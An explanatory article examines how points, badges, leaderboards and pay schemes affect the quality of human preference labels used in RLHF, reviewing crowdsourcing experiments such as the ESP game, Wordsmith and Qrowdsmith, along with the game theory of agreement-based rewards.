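# Does gamifying human feedback improve or corrupt the labels used to align AI models?

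## How human feedback trains models, and where game elements enter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get much of their manner, and some of their caution, from people who compared model answers and picked the better one. Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of documents, until it can continue almost any passage. That alone doesn't make it helpful or safe, so they add a second stage, post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Human judgement enters mostly at this stage, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator (anyone who labels data or judges model answers, paid or unpaid) chooses between two answers, and the developer trains the model to write more answers like the ones annotators choose.

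Developers need a large number of these judgements, and making them is dull work. Most developers pay for it by the task or the hour. Some of it uses gamification, which adds game elements such as points, badges, levels or leaderboards to a task that is not a game. Whether these incentives improve or spoil the labels depends on what earns the reward and how the developer uses the labels.

### The path of one preference label

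Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a core reason comparison data works so well.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the developer has the model write two answers. Answer A recommends blotting, cold water and a mild detergent. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but recommends hot water and bleach, which would ruin the wool. An annotator picks A and may also rate how much better it is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, whereas a five-point scale has "tie" as its middle option. For training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only a preference label, which records which of the two answers a person judged better.

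A label shows only which answer the annotator preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be the less bad of two wrong ones, and that the model can still learn from it. Models differ in how they write, so developers prefer labels on answers from the model in training or a closely related one. Older labels therefore become less useful, and developers have to collect new ones in a hurry. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data company costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

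With enough labels in hand, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, predicting how well people will like that answer. The link between those numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

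If the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 annotators in 100 would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a prediction of 0.5.

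Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had assigned to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. The size of the adjustment to the scores is proportional to one minus the assigned probability, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. The less expected vote, B, therefore changes the scores nearly three times as much as a vote for A, whether it came from an expert who noticed the bleach or from someone who clicked the wrong button.

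The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The method is attractive because it can use far more answers than any workforce could read, but it can also spread a habit shared by a few hundred annotators to every conversation the model has. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same kind of labels without a separate reward model. It applies the same S-shaped curve to the language model's own probabilities, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to a frozen copy of the model.

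### Red-teaming data and bug reports

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly, so that the developer can fix the fault. Each successful attempt yields a prompt and the model's response, rather than a pair of answers to compare.

A developer can turn such a find into a safety training example by pairing the prompt with the answer the model should have given. It can also keep the prompt to test later models, as OpenAI does when it checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. Or it can leave the model unchanged and fix a safeguard around it, such as a classifier that screens conversations. Bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for each valid report of a fault, contribute to the same work. Anthropic lists a bug bounty, real-time classifiers and rapid response to jailbreaks among the protections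 meant to stop Claude Opus 5 from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

One good bug report can justify a fix, whereas preference labels are useful only in bulk. Careless preference labels can skew the average without anyone noticing them individually, while a worthless bug report wastes the time of the person who has to read and reject it.

### Game elements, pay, and what earns them

A game with a purpose is designed so that playing it produces useful data. The classic example is the ESP game of 2004, in which pairs of strangers labelled images. Gamification is a lighter approach that keeps the existing task and adds a score, a badge for the hundredth label, or a public ranking.

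Annotators may earn a fixed sum per task, an hourly wage, a prize for finishing near the top of a contest, a bounty per accepted report, or nothing. The range of hourly rates has widened as developers look for expertise. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At the lower end, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about contract trainers, describes a former journalist who answered an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour. The advertisement led to Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, and her contract required monitoring software on her computer. She spent hours on each task, writing a plausible user request, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal, but the project stopped two days after she started.

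Whether the reward is money or points matters, but probably less than what people are rewarded for. They can be rewarded for volume, agreement or correctness.

Rewards for volume, such as piece rates and leaderboards that rank people by items completed, give credit for each label regardless of which answer the annotator chose. At 50 cents a comparison, an annotator who spends three minutes reading each one earns $10 an hour, while one who glances at each for thirty seconds earns $60.

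Annotators earn a reward for agreement when their answer matches someone else's. This kind of reward needs no answer key, so it is easy to use on any material. However, an annotator does best by predicting what the other person will enter, and that prediction only sometimes matches the annotator's honest judgement.

Organisers can reward correct answers only if somebody already knows the right answer or can check it. They usually use gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in among the real ones to check annotators. A bug bounty also rewards correctness, since the company can try the reported prompt and see whether the fault appears. But there may be no known answer to which of two competent essays on the same subject is better, and organisers want human preferences largely because of cases like that.

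Hourly pay is tied to none of these. It pays for time, which removes the reason to rush but adds no other incentive, and that may be why the contract came with monitoring software. A leaderboard can be tied to any of the three, depending on what the score counts, so whether it helps depends on the score.

### Four measures of a good label

Label quality covers at least four quantities, and a scheme can raise one while lowering another.

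Accuracy is the share of labels that match known answers. It is the easiest measure to interpret, but it requires an answer key.

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item, usually corrected for chance. The most common corrected measure, Cohen's kappa, is (observed - chance)/(1 - chance), where "observed" is the share of items on which the annotators agreed and "chance" is the share on which they would be expected to agree by luck. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than luck. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of its authors judged the same 50 pairs of answers for helpfulness and agreed on 80 percent, with a kappa of 0.58. Two AI judges, working on a different and much larger set of pairs, agreed on 84 percent, but with a kappa of only 0.44. The raw percentages alone would therefore rank the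 two pairs of judges in the wrong order. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives about 52 percent for the people and roughly 71 percent for the AI judges, whose verdicts must have fallen mostly on one side.

Low agreement is also poor evidence of carelessness. On summaries of Reddit posts, the same two people, with shared written instructions and good reason to try hard, agreed on 60 percent of pairs, for a kappa of 0.21. Some comparisons are close, and honest people disagree about them. Readers of published work often can't check how much annotators agreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections contained no agreement statistics.

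The information a label adds is how much the developer learns from it beyond what they could already have guessed. Developers can measure this with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model already scores answer A four points above answer B, the formula gives A a 98 percent chance of winning, and one more label on that pair adds about 0.13 bits on average. A label on a pair that the reward model scores as even can add up to a full bit. Easy comparisons therefore produce accurate, unanimous labels that improve the reward model very little.

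A label is valid if it reflects the annotator's real judgement of what they were asked to judge. Validity is the hardest of the four to observe, because a considered choice and an idle click leave the same record.

Annotators can agree perfectly and still label no better than chance. Suppose two annotators judge 1,000 pairs of answers in which length has nothing to do with quality, and each independently decides to pick the longer answer. They agree on every pair. Since the longer answer appears on the left about half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent and their kappa is a perfect 1. Yet they pick the better answer only about half the time, and a line of code that counts words could have produced the same labels. They would fail a gold question like the wool jumper, where the longer answer is the bad one, but would get full marks on a set of gold questions whose right answers happened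 to be the longer ones.

The example is artificial, but Lambert lists a preference for wordy answers among the known biases in preference data. Machine judges can also be consistent without being accurate. Banerjee and colleagues ran their labelling model 32 times on each helpfulness pair, shuffling the order of the answers, and on average 91.9 percent of its verdicts matched the majority verdict for that pair. They caution that this consistency does not show that the verdicts reflect human preferences, so they separately compared their evaluation judge with people.

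### How much training still relies on people

Another AI model can pick the better answer in the annotator's place, and developers now use such AI feedback on a large scale. Lambert acknowledges that the exact split between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Documents from three leading companies establish little more than that both are in use, and none gives shares. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes paid workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, alongside synthetic data from other models and a written constitution that sets out the values the company wants. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists both human-preference data and synthetic data in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content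 for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions synthetic data from its own earlier models, user interactions, and material that the company and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals, but does not list preference labels separately.

Cost explains most of the shift towards AI feedback. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and one from a model costs less than a cent, and describes AI feedback as having become the default. The lecture also gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisier than AI labels but lack their systematic bias. That is a reasonable starting assumption for honest annotators, but it fails once a reward pushes all of them the same way, because shared errors do not average out.

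Open projects can now do without new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe that used no newly commissioned human annotation. Stages with checkable rewards, such as mathematics and code, come early. The RLHF stage comes last because a preference reward on open-ended writing is the most exposed to gaming. That stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0 percent, a gain the other stages had not produced.

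Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labelled and AI-labelled data at equal cost, pricing a human label at $1.30 and an AI-labelled example at one or two cents. Up to $1,000, the AI-labelled data matched or beat the human data on helpfulness for all three small open models they trained. The human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, the human data never caught up. The evidence is stronger on cost than on quality, because an AI also judged which answers won, and its judgments were checked against people's on just 50 pairs per task. The human datasets also differed a good deal, and one widely used source did much worse than another even after cleaning.

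The leading developers still buy human work. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Roughly two thirds of the revenue goes to contractors, but much of that pays for ideal answers and grading criteria, so these figures don't measure preference labelling. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, does describe human feedback as central to post-training, and Lambert reports that frontier companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The later research that Lambert summarises favours having AI models label most pairs and people label the hard ones, which are also the pairs for which an organiser is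 least likely to have a gold answer.

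## What points, badges and leaderboards do to effort and accuracy

Researchers have tested game elements mostly on simple labelling work, such as tagging photographs. They give some annotators a plain version of the task and others a version with points, badges or a leaderboard, then compare how much work each group does and how often its labels match a reference set. People given the game version often do more work. The effect on accuracy is much less settled, and some of the most impressive gains shrink after accounting for other differences between the two versions.

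### The favourable results

*Quality through Flow and Immersion* (Eickhoff, Harris and colleagues, 2012) describes an early success with a game about web search. Annotators were offered two cents to read a web page and judge whether it was relevant to a topic, or two cents to play one round of the game. A keyword from the page slid down the screen while a corner box showed the sentence it came from. The player steered the keyword into one of four buckets, for the real topic, two random topics and "other". Players scored more points the more they agreed with one another, and the keywords fell faster after every ten judgements. A game lasted up to five rounds and ended with a high-score table.

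The game was popular with its 795 players, who made 105,221 judgements for a total of $27.74. Players could collect the two cents after one round, but 71 percent of games went on longer. Almost 80 percent of players came back for another game, compared with 23 percent for ordinary tasks. Eickhoff and colleagues counted 84 percent of the game's labels as free. Players effectively earned 18 cents an hour, a tenth of what the plain task paid.

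The reference labels came from assessors at NIST, the US standards institute. Annotators on the plain task matched them 73 percent of the time, and players only 65 percent. The game came out ahead, at 82 percent, after Eickhoff and colleagues pooled all the votes on each page, of which there were 32 on average. But pooling can help a plain task too. If 73 percent is the accuracy of a single plain judgement, and annotators make their mistakes independently, then a majority of three is right with probability

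0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 ≈ 0.82

which equals the game's figure, at a cost of six cents a page. Real mistakes are less independent than that. Thirty-three independent players with an accuracy of 65 percent would produce a correct majority about 96 percent of the time, so the players in this game must often have gone wrong together.

Individual votes also became less accurate as the game sped up. In the first round, players' votes matched NIST's 72 percent of the time, about the same as on the plain task, but by the fifth round the rate had fallen to 54 percent. An earlier version had no limit on rounds, and Eickhoff and colleagues considered the labels from its late rounds highly doubtful because players had switched to trying to survive as long as possible. Most of the loss in accuracy seems to have come from the game's speed, with little from the points and leaderboard.

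The study also reports less cheating in the game, 2.3 percent of judgements compared with 13.5 percent on the plain task. However, it identified cheats mostly by how often they disagreed with the majority, and the game gave points for agreeing. Players' answers to repeated items are better evidence, since they matched 70 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent on the plain task.

*Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives* (Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues, 2015) compared an ordinary form for tagging images with Wordsmith, a game that had points, levels, badges and an hourly leaderboard. Both paid two cents for tagging one image with two keywords. Players could then continue without further pay, and they tagged 32 images each on average. The game collected 41,206 keywords from 423 players, and the form collected 1,200 from 600 people. Feyisetan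 and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison of volume means little, since people using the form could tag only one image.

The Wordsmith researchers put more weight on quality. They compared keywords with tags from the earlier ESP game, and those from Wordsmith matched at a rate of 52.5 percent, against 42.9 percent for those from a non-game form. In a second experiment, they paid ten cents for 11 images from a much larger pool, and the form did better, scoring 48.4 percent against 41.2 to 47.1 percent for three versions of the game. They attribute the low scores to the size of the pool, but the form's score rose with the same pool.

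The game produced 5,708 new keywords and the form produced 111. A keyword counted as new if it was missing from the reference set and enough annotators agreed on it. Most of the gap comes from the larger number of keywords entered in the game. About 14 of every hundred keywords entered in the game were new, compared with 9 on the form. In the second experiment, the rates were 11 to 13 per hundred in the game and 10 on the form. Wordsmith also rejected duplicates and non-English words and banned common words at higher levels. Those filters may explain some of the difference that the paper attributes to the game elements.

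Researchers often cite a 2017 review by Morschheuser and colleagues as evidence that gamification generally helps. It covered gamified crowdsourcing, where an organiser splits work among many people online. *Qrowdsmith* (Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues, 2023) summarises the review as linking gamification to more contributions and greater accuracy than money alone. *Game On?* (Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues, 2026) notes the review's caveats that results varied with the context and the people involved, and that few studies measured things like enjoyment with a validated questionnaire. In most of the studies, the game elements were also the main reward, whereas people who label for a living work mainly for pay.

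### More work without better labels

Lessel, Altmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification in a Microtask Setting*, asked 106 unpaid volunteers to read and classify lines from shop receipts for as long as they liked. One group had no game elements, one had a fixed set of points, badges and a leaderboard, and three had some choice over their game elements. The five groups did not differ significantly in the number of tasks solved or in the share solved correctly, which was 72 percent with the fixed set and 73 percent without game elements. People with the fixed set solved more tasks on average, 61.6 against 47.8 for people with none, but the medians were 39.5 and 40, and one person in the fixed group solved 306.

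Lessel and colleagues found a difference only after they regrouped people by what they had done. The 23 who had chosen or changed their game elements averaged 82 tasks, and the 47 who had worked without any averaged 37. The researchers take this as support for letting people customise the game, and they checked that the 23 hadn't said beforehand that they were willing to do more. But someone who stays for 200 tasks has more time to try the settings than someone who leaves after 20, so staying longer could explain the customising. Maddalena and colleagues summarise what appears to be this experiment as finding significantly more submissions with gamification, which overstates the result.

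Mekler and colleagues ran a series of experiments on a more subjective task, tagging the moods that abstract art conveys. *Quest for quality* (Krohmann, Rank and colleagues, 2025), a review of gamified labelling systems, reports that game elements in these experiments increased the number of tags without making people more interested in the task for its own sake. The 2017 experiment in the series suggested that more tags may go with lower quality. In a 2013 experiment, annotators who were told how their tags would help science gave more sensible tags.

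Gamboa and colleagues report that the gamified versions of two other visual tasks produced worse labels. Carlier and colleagues (2016) compared a standard version of object segmentation, or marking exactly which part of an image belongs to an object, with a game version. The game produced considerably worse segmentations, apparently because people concentrated on playing. Walter and colleagues (2022) paid annotators to label 3D meshes, which are digital models of surfaces. The gamified group collected more data, although this effect weakened among people who did the task repeatedly. Its labels were also less often correct than those of the non-gamified group. Krohmann and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment among generally positive evaluations.

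### Points against cash

Maddalena and colleagues tested game rewards against money on Qrowdsmith, a platform they had built. They recruited 800 paid annotators, 100 for each of eight conditions, to count vehicles and people in street photographs for which they already had correct counts. Four conditions paired either a plain or a gamified version of the task with either one required photo for £0.20 or 11 for £0.50. The gamified version had points, levels, badges, a scoreboard and a chat. In the other four conditions, annotators did 11 photos in the gamified version. When they clicked to leave, they were offered one reward for doing 11 more, which differed by condition: a special badge, 11 extra points, the ability to see another annotator's answers, or another £0.50. In every condition, people could also continue without an offer for as long as they liked.

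| Reward for 11 more photos | Saw the offer | Accepted | Did at least one more photo | Finished all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 96 | 53 | 43 | 34 |
| 11 points | 95 | 48 | 30 | 17 |
| Special badge | 93 | 51 | 24 | 16 |
| Seeing another person's answers | 91 | 33 | 14 | 7 |

Nearly as many people accepted the badge as the money, but more than half of those who accepted the badge left without doing any extra photos. Money was about twice as effective as points or a badge at getting people to finish.

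The game elements on their own did little. Annotators in the gamified version did 10 or 11 percent more voluntary photos than those in the plain version, but the medians were lower, and Maddalena and colleagues attribute the increase to a few very involved people. The totals for the four offers are just as noisy. The group that could earn a look at someone else's answers did 2,499 photos, second to the money group's 2,800, even though only seven people completed that offer. Its lead over the points and badge groups came entirely from photos done before people saw any offer. Afterward it did only 129, compared with 303 for the points group and 299 for the badge group.

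Quality fell after people accepted an offer, whatever the reward. Quality was scored from 0 to 1 by how close a count was to the true number, so counting seven cars when there were nine scored 0.71. The drop was largest for people who took money. They also worked faster and agreed less with one another than people who took a game reward. Maddalena and colleagues suspect that they were trying to maximise their profit. That is plausible, but everyone saw the photos in the same order, so some of the drop could come from harder photos in later rounds or from tiredness. Average quality across all the work differed by only a few hundredths between the eight conditions.

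The paper describes these results inconsistently. In the abstract, Maddalena and colleagues write that gamified offers reduced both the quantity and the quality of work compared with letting people carry on voluntarily. In the results section, they report that the groups with game rewards annotated more photos than the groups with no offer, and that the rewards had little to no effect on the typical annotator. In the conclusion, they associate all the offers with higher quality, which contradicts the drop they reported earlier. The figures best support a modest reading, in which a minority of annotators did somewhat more work for game rewards, about twice as many did so for money, and the additional work was worse.

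They also advise organisers to recruit new people instead of paying bonuses. Annotators who accepted the cash offer had averaged 21 photos each for the original 50 pence, and then averaged a further 16. But the 16 includes nine people who quit early and never received the bonus. The bonus bought about 20 photos per 50 pence paid out, so the case for new recruits rests mainly on quality.

### The same task with and without points

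Gamboa and colleagues ran the cleanest recent test, which left the labelling task unchanged. Annotators earned ten cents a session for looking at five images and deciding whether a box marked on each one contained a car or part of one. The gamified version added experience points, badges, a progress bar, a way to rate the task and some choice in how to complete the training. After an exploratory study with 89 valid participants, the researchers repeated the comparison with 470, of whom 293 had the plain version and 177 the gamified one.

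They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which takes account of both missed cars and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × cars found / (2 × cars found + cars missed + false alarms)

The median score was 0.89 in both versions, which is what someone gets for finding four cars and making one mistake. Median enjoyment was 5.71 in the plain version and 5.86 in the gamified one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median annotator completed the maximum of three sessions in both versions, so this experiment could hardly have detected an increase in effort.

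Gamboa and colleagues found a faint sign of harm, with six of seven subgroup estimates of the effect on accuracy below zero. However, these subgroups are the same 470 people divided in three different ways, and only the estimate for women, a drop of 0.14, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the exploratory study the estimate for women was a gain of 0.15, so neither estimate is strong evidence. The task was also easy. Even people whom the researchers excluded for inconsistent questionnaire answers had a median score of 0.82, which left little room for a reward to improve accuracy.

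Researchers in this field rarely repeat experiments in this way. Krohmann and colleagues reviewed 56 articles from a search they ran in January 2024 and concluded that knowledge of how to design these systems is immature. Forty-five of the articles mainly presented a particular working system. Only one platform, Mekler's for abstract art, had been used by people outside the team that built it. The reviewers identified 13 design ideas and rated the knowledge behind four of them as mature, including showing people their progress and telling them what their labels are for. They gave a low rating to tailoring the game to each person because experiments had found neutral or mixed effects.

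### Why the experiments disagree

Many of these studies changed the task itself when they added game elements, which partly explains their results. The players in Eickhoff and colleagues' game never saw a whole web page, and nobody told them they were judging relevance. Carlier's annotators had to play a game as well as outline an object. In experiments that left the basic task alone, such as those by Lessel and colleagues and Gamboa and colleagues, game elements made almost no difference to accuracy.

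What earned the points probably matters as well. Annotators on Qrowdsmith got one point for each photo they completed, right or wrong, and volunteers with the fixed set of game elements on the receipt task got ten points per task with no feedback on their answers. Wordsmith gave bonus points for keywords that matched known tags, and the web-search game gave points for agreement with other players. The two favourable results therefore come from games whose score depended at least partly on the content of the answer. This fits the idea that a leaderboard's value depends on what its score rewards, but Wordsmith's filters and the web-search game's 32 votes per page may also have helped. None of these experiments varied only what earned the points, a comparison that Maddalena and colleagues suggest for future work.

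Points may be a volunteer's only reward for doing another task, while someone on a paid platform can always leave for another paid task. Some paid annotators still continue without pay, which both Eickhoff and colleagues and Feyisetan and colleagues took as evidence of their game's appeal. But neither study had a plain version in which people could do the same. Maddalena and colleagues included one, and 99 of the 100 annotators who had to label just one photo in it went on to do more, about 17 each on average. Unpaid extra work is therefore weak evidence that a game is fun.

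Game elements can also raise the average by motivating only a few people. One Wordsmith player tagged 501 images in a version where the average was 33. In the receipt experiment, the fixed set of game elements raised the average number of tasks but didn't change the median. That may satisfy an organiser who only wants many labels, but it doesn't mean the game motivated most people.

Finally, most of these experiments were short, and game elements may motivate people less over time. Walter's gamified annotators lost some of their extra productivity with repetition. On Qrowdsmith, the gaps between badges and levels grew from a few points to hundreds and then thousands, and Maddalena and colleagues think the effect of such rewards is limited because the next one eventually takes too much work. A contract for preference labels can run for six weeks, so an experiment with three ten-cent sessions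 is weak evidence of how annotators will work in the fifth week.

### Whether rewards displace interest

Rewards could also do harm less directly, by displacing the interest that people already had in a task. This effect is called motivation crowding, and psychologists also study it as overjustification. Feyisetan and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett in which rewards undermined children's interest in an activity. If points had that effect, annotators who once read the answers out of curiosity might start reading only for the score, and stop bothering when the score no longer excited them.

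The labelling experiments show little sign of this. Feyisetan and colleagues looked for a fall in output after adding game elements and found none. Lessel and colleagues asked volunteers how interesting they had found the receipts. The average rating was 2.5 out of 5 without game elements and 2.3 with the fixed set, and the difference was not significant. But these are weak tests, because the volunteers may have had little interest in receipts to begin with, and the researchers never removed the game elements to see what people did next.

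Qrowdsmith comes a little closer to such a test, because annotators who had completed the bonus photos earned only the ordinary points for continuing. Of the 34 people who had earned the money, 17 continued, as did 8 of the 17 who had earned points and 4 of the 16 who had earned the badge. If cash had destroyed their interest, one would expect fewer of the first group to continue. But people who finish a bonus are likely to be keener than average, and these numbers are very small.

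Feyisetan and colleagues expect crowding to be a bigger risk where people already care about the cause, as in citizen science or disaster relief. A volunteer who tests chatbots because of safety concerns is closer to that situation than someone paid two cents to tag photographs.

### Tasks without a right answer

Most of these tasks have answers that somebody can check, such as the number of buses in a photograph. The tasks in Krohmann and colleagues' review mainly involve putting tags, labels, boxes and outlines on images, text, audio and sensor data. None of the experiments above asked people to choose between two model answers. The closest cases are Mekler's mood tags and a 2024 experiment by Jenadeleh and colleagues, in which people subjectively judged image quality. According to Gamboa and colleagues, immediate feedback in the 2024 experiment made the work quicker and more pleasant but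 did not affect performance.

The findings on time pressure and the influence of a few very active players should still carry over to preference labels. Two long answers take far more reading than a keyword, so players in a hurry have more to skip. Very active players could matter more than they do for photographs, because someone who counts buses accurately adds a lot of good data, while someone who compares chatbot answers adds a lot of their own taste. Unless the developer limits or reweights those players' labels, the reward model will learn their taste in proportion to their share of the data.

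Points for accuracy are much harder to transfer to human feedback for AI models. Krohmann and colleagues describe a workaround for labels whose quality nobody can judge yet. The annotator gets a few points immediately and a digital egg, which hatches into more points once there is enough evidence to assess the label. When an annotator compares two competent essays on the same subject, the only such evidence may be what other annotators chose.

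## Why rewarding agreement produces easy answers

Output agreement, which rewards two annotators for giving the same answer, is the simplest way to reward annotators without an answer key. The best-known example is the ESP game, which gave players points for labeling an image with the same word. This rule made the labels nearly always correct, but it also made many of them obvious.

### The rules and the early evidence

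The game paired two people at random and showed them the same image. They couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses. Each typed words until both had entered the same one, which became a label for the image and earned them both points. A pair had two and a half minutes to label up to 15 images and got a large bonus for finishing the set. They could skip an image only if both players passed.

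*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) explains that players were told only to "think like each other", not to describe anything. The image was all that two strangers shared, so the easiest way to match was to type something about it.

Once a pair agreed on a word, the game added it to a list of up to six banned words shown with the image in later games. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected the first labels to be general ones like "man" or "picture", and hoped the bans would push later pairs towards more specific ones. In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels for 293,760 images.

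The labels did well on every test that von Ahn and Dabbish tried. When the researchers searched for ten randomly chosen labels, all the images that came up made sense. They also asked 15 people who hadn't played to describe 20 images in six words each, and for every image, those people came up with at least five of the six labels from the game. Another 15 people looked at six labels for each of 20 images and said they would use 5.1 of them, on average, to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it. They judged that only 1.7 percent of the labels had nothing to do with the image.

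These results are strong evidence that the labels were accurate, but none of the tests marked a label down for being obvious. The comparison with other people's descriptions favoured obvious labels, because a label passed if somebody else had thought of it too. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) noted in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that Microsoft's image search already returned 150 million results for "car". Correctly labelling one more picture "car" adds very little to those results, whereas the label "talbot 1923" might help somebody find the picture.

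### Why common words pay

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, model play on a single image. The words relevant to the image vary in how common they are in English. Each player first chooses how much effort to make. A low-effort player thinks of a few of the more common words, while a high-effort player draws from all the relevant words, although common ones are still more likely to come to mind. Each player then decides what order to type their words in, without knowing which words their partner has thought of.

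Jain and Parkes start with players who want to match as early as possible and don't care which word they match on. This fairly describes a timed game that gives the same points for every match. If one player types common words first, the other should too. Given that order, low effort is the best choice whether the partner's effort is low or high. Low effort with common words first is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof works for any word frequencies, unless all the words are equally common. It also doesn't assume that players dislike effort, since they would choose easy words anyway to match sooner.

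If players instead have plenty of time and care only about matching on the rarest word they can, they should type their rare words first, and high effort by both players can be an equilibrium. Jain and Parkes prove this for word frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. English roughly follows this law. The points must also rise suitably as words get rarer. For example, each word could be worth a fixed number of points more than the next more common word, or at least twice as much. Low effort by both players remains an equilibrium.

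Take a photograph of an oak, with four relevant words: "tree", "green", "leaves" and "oak". Suppose their frequencies are in the ratio 12:6:4:3, which fits Zipf's law, and each player thinks of two different words. A low-effort player draws from the first three and never thinks of "oak". To represent the clock, a match is worth 100 points if both players' first words are the same and 50 if it takes a second word. In the two versions that reward rarity, there is no clock, players type their rarer word first, and the points depend on the word they match on. Both players receive the same score, which on average comes to:

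| Scoring | Both low effort | One low, one high | Both high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: 100 for a first-word match, 50 for a later one | 89 | 82 | 78 |
| Rarity: tree 50, green 100, leaves 150, oak 200 | 93 | 81 | 86 |
| Rarity: tree 50, green 100, leaves 200, oak 400 | 104 | 90 | 110 |

When speed counts, low effort scores better whatever the partner does. When points rise in steps of 50, a player whose partner is making a high effort gets 86 for doing the same and 81 for low effort, so high effort by both is an equilibrium. But two low-effort players get 93 each, mainly because they always match. High effort by both scores higher than low effort by both only on the doubling scale. Even then, a pair who have settled into easy words would have to switch together, because a player who switches alone drops from 104 to 90. A bonus for rare words can therefore make it possible for players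 to settle on specific labels, but that doesn't mean they are likely to.

In practice, an organiser also can't know in advance which words are relevant to an image, because the game is used to find them. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and correcting them after more people have played.

### A program that never saw the image

Robertson and colleagues found many easy words in Google Image Labeler, Google's version of the ESP game. Of 496 images labelled "guy", 81 percent were also labelled "man". More than a tenth of all banned words were colours. A player who recognised an oak had little reason to type "oak" when "tree" or "green" was much more likely to match.

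They then wrote a program that played the game with only the banned words as input. It scored each candidate word by taking how common the word was as a label and multiplying that by the probability, for each banned word, that the banned word was already on the list when players added the candidate. In one game, the banned words were "car" and "suv". The program tried "wheels" and "vehicle", then matched its partner on "truck".

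The program played 205 games covering 1,335 images. It matched its partner on 69 percent of all images, and on 81 percent of the 1,105 that had at least one banned word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the images with no banned words. So the list of banned words, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced to get more specific labels, also made the next label easy to guess.

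The players were harder to replace than one might conclude from the 81 percent figure. The program typed about four words per image, and only 17 percent of all its words produced a match, so a developer who used its guesses directly as labels would have collected many poor ones. The human partner still had to pick out the word that fitted. But that partner had usually typed the matching word second or third, so the program was succeeding by matching people's early, ordinary guesses.

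Robertson and colleagues also measured the information in each label, in bits, by how badly the program predicted it. The first label on an image carried 9.2 bits and the fifth only 7.5. But individual players' guesses rose from 8.7 bits for the first word they typed to 11.7 for the fifth and later ones. Some of those late words were probably just odd, but people were also thinking of less predictable things to say about the images, and a rule that stopped at the first match discarded most of them.

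### What happened at Google

Google Image Labeler originally gave 100 points for any match. By May 2007, many players had realised they could score easily with "man", "people" or "photo", according to the blog post *Google Image Labeler Is More Exciting* (2007). Google changed the score to between 50 and 150 points, depending on how specific the word was. For a picture of a red Corvette, "corvette" earned more than "car". Google also lengthened rounds from 90 seconds to two minutes. Both changes brought the game closer to the conditions under which Jain and Parkes found that high effort could be worthwhile.

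The new scoring doesn't seem to have gone far enough. Under it, Robertson and colleagues' program averaged 104 points a match, slightly more than the old flat rate. When they had it pursue points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95 percent of the time. The researchers proposed making the points proportional to how unpredictable a word was, or blocking words like "black" for the first ten seconds, but hadn't yet tried either idea on players.

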